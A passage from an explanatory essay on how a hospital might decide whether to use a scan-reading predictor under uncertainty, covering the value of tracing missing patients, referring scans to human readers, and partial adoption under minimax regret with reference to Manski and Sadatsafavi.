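| 100 | 1.11 |
| All | 1.14 |

Tracing one patient has no value, because even if the predictor was right about that patient, its expected error rate would fall only to 11.3%, and the hospital would still use its readers. Tracing twenty provides almost 90% of the possible value. In a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year, it would prevent about 500 errors a year on average, which would probably justify considerable effort to find the patients. The calculation assumes the traced patients are a random sample of the missing ones. If only the healthier ones agree to come back, the hospital will learn much less than the table indicates.

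Sadatsafavi and colleagues make this kind of calculation for a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack. They built the model with data from outside the United States and estimated the value of testing it on American patients first. They measured that value in net benefit, which is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, with false alarms weighted by their importance relative to correct ones. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 2% implicitly values one correct alarm as much as avoiding 49 false ones. At that threshold, a test on 1,000 patients was worth 806 additional correct alarms a year across the country, or 39,500 fewer false ones. Testing more than about 4,000 patients added little.

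### Abstaining

A hospital can use the predictor for some scans and its readers for others. Suppose the 28% of patients with no known diagnosis are all visitors from another region, so staff can recognise them in advance. The hospital can use the predictor for local patients, for whom it has counted the predictor's errors, and give the visitors' scans to its readers. The predictor's errors on local patients amount to 2% of all scans. If the readers are wrong on 10% of the visitors' scans, they add errors on another 2.8% of all scans, for a total of 4.8%.

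This is less than half the readers' own error rate, and it no longer includes an unknown part. Even a hospital that follows minimax would now use the predictor for 72% of its scans. A hospital that follows minimax regret would also use it for one in ten of the visitors, and its largest regret over all scans would be 2.5 points.

Abstaining works this well only if staff can tell in advance which cases lack evidence. More often, the predictor itself refers low-confidence scans to human readers. That helps only if its confidence tends to be lower on the scans it would get wrong. The readers also need enough time for the referred scans, which may be harder than average.

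### Limited use

Minimax regret recommends partial use even if the hospital learns nothing from it. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, extends the rule to repeated decisions, so that the share changes as evidence arrives. Suppose the hospital spends a year tracing half of the missing patients, and the errors it finds among them amount to 1% of all scans. The predictor's error rate is now known to be between 3% and 17%. The predictor's recommended share rises from 29% to 50%, and the largest possible regret falls to 3.5 points. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that institutions that always favour existing practice may never find out whether an innovation is better.

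The argument from learning is stronger for treatments than for predictors. Nobody can learn what a new drug does until someone takes it, but a hospital can count a predictor's errors without showing doctors its answers. Limited use is still necessary to find out whether patients do better when doctors see those answers, though it does not recover the data on missing patients.

Splitting also means that two patients with identical scans can get different answers because of a random draw. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses the possibility that a society prefers equal treatment. Before the draw, every patient has the same 29% chance of going to the predictor, and some people will consider that equal enough. A hospital that disagrees has to send either every patient to the predictor or none. Its largest regret would be 20 points with the predictor and 8 with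 the readers, so it would keep the readers.
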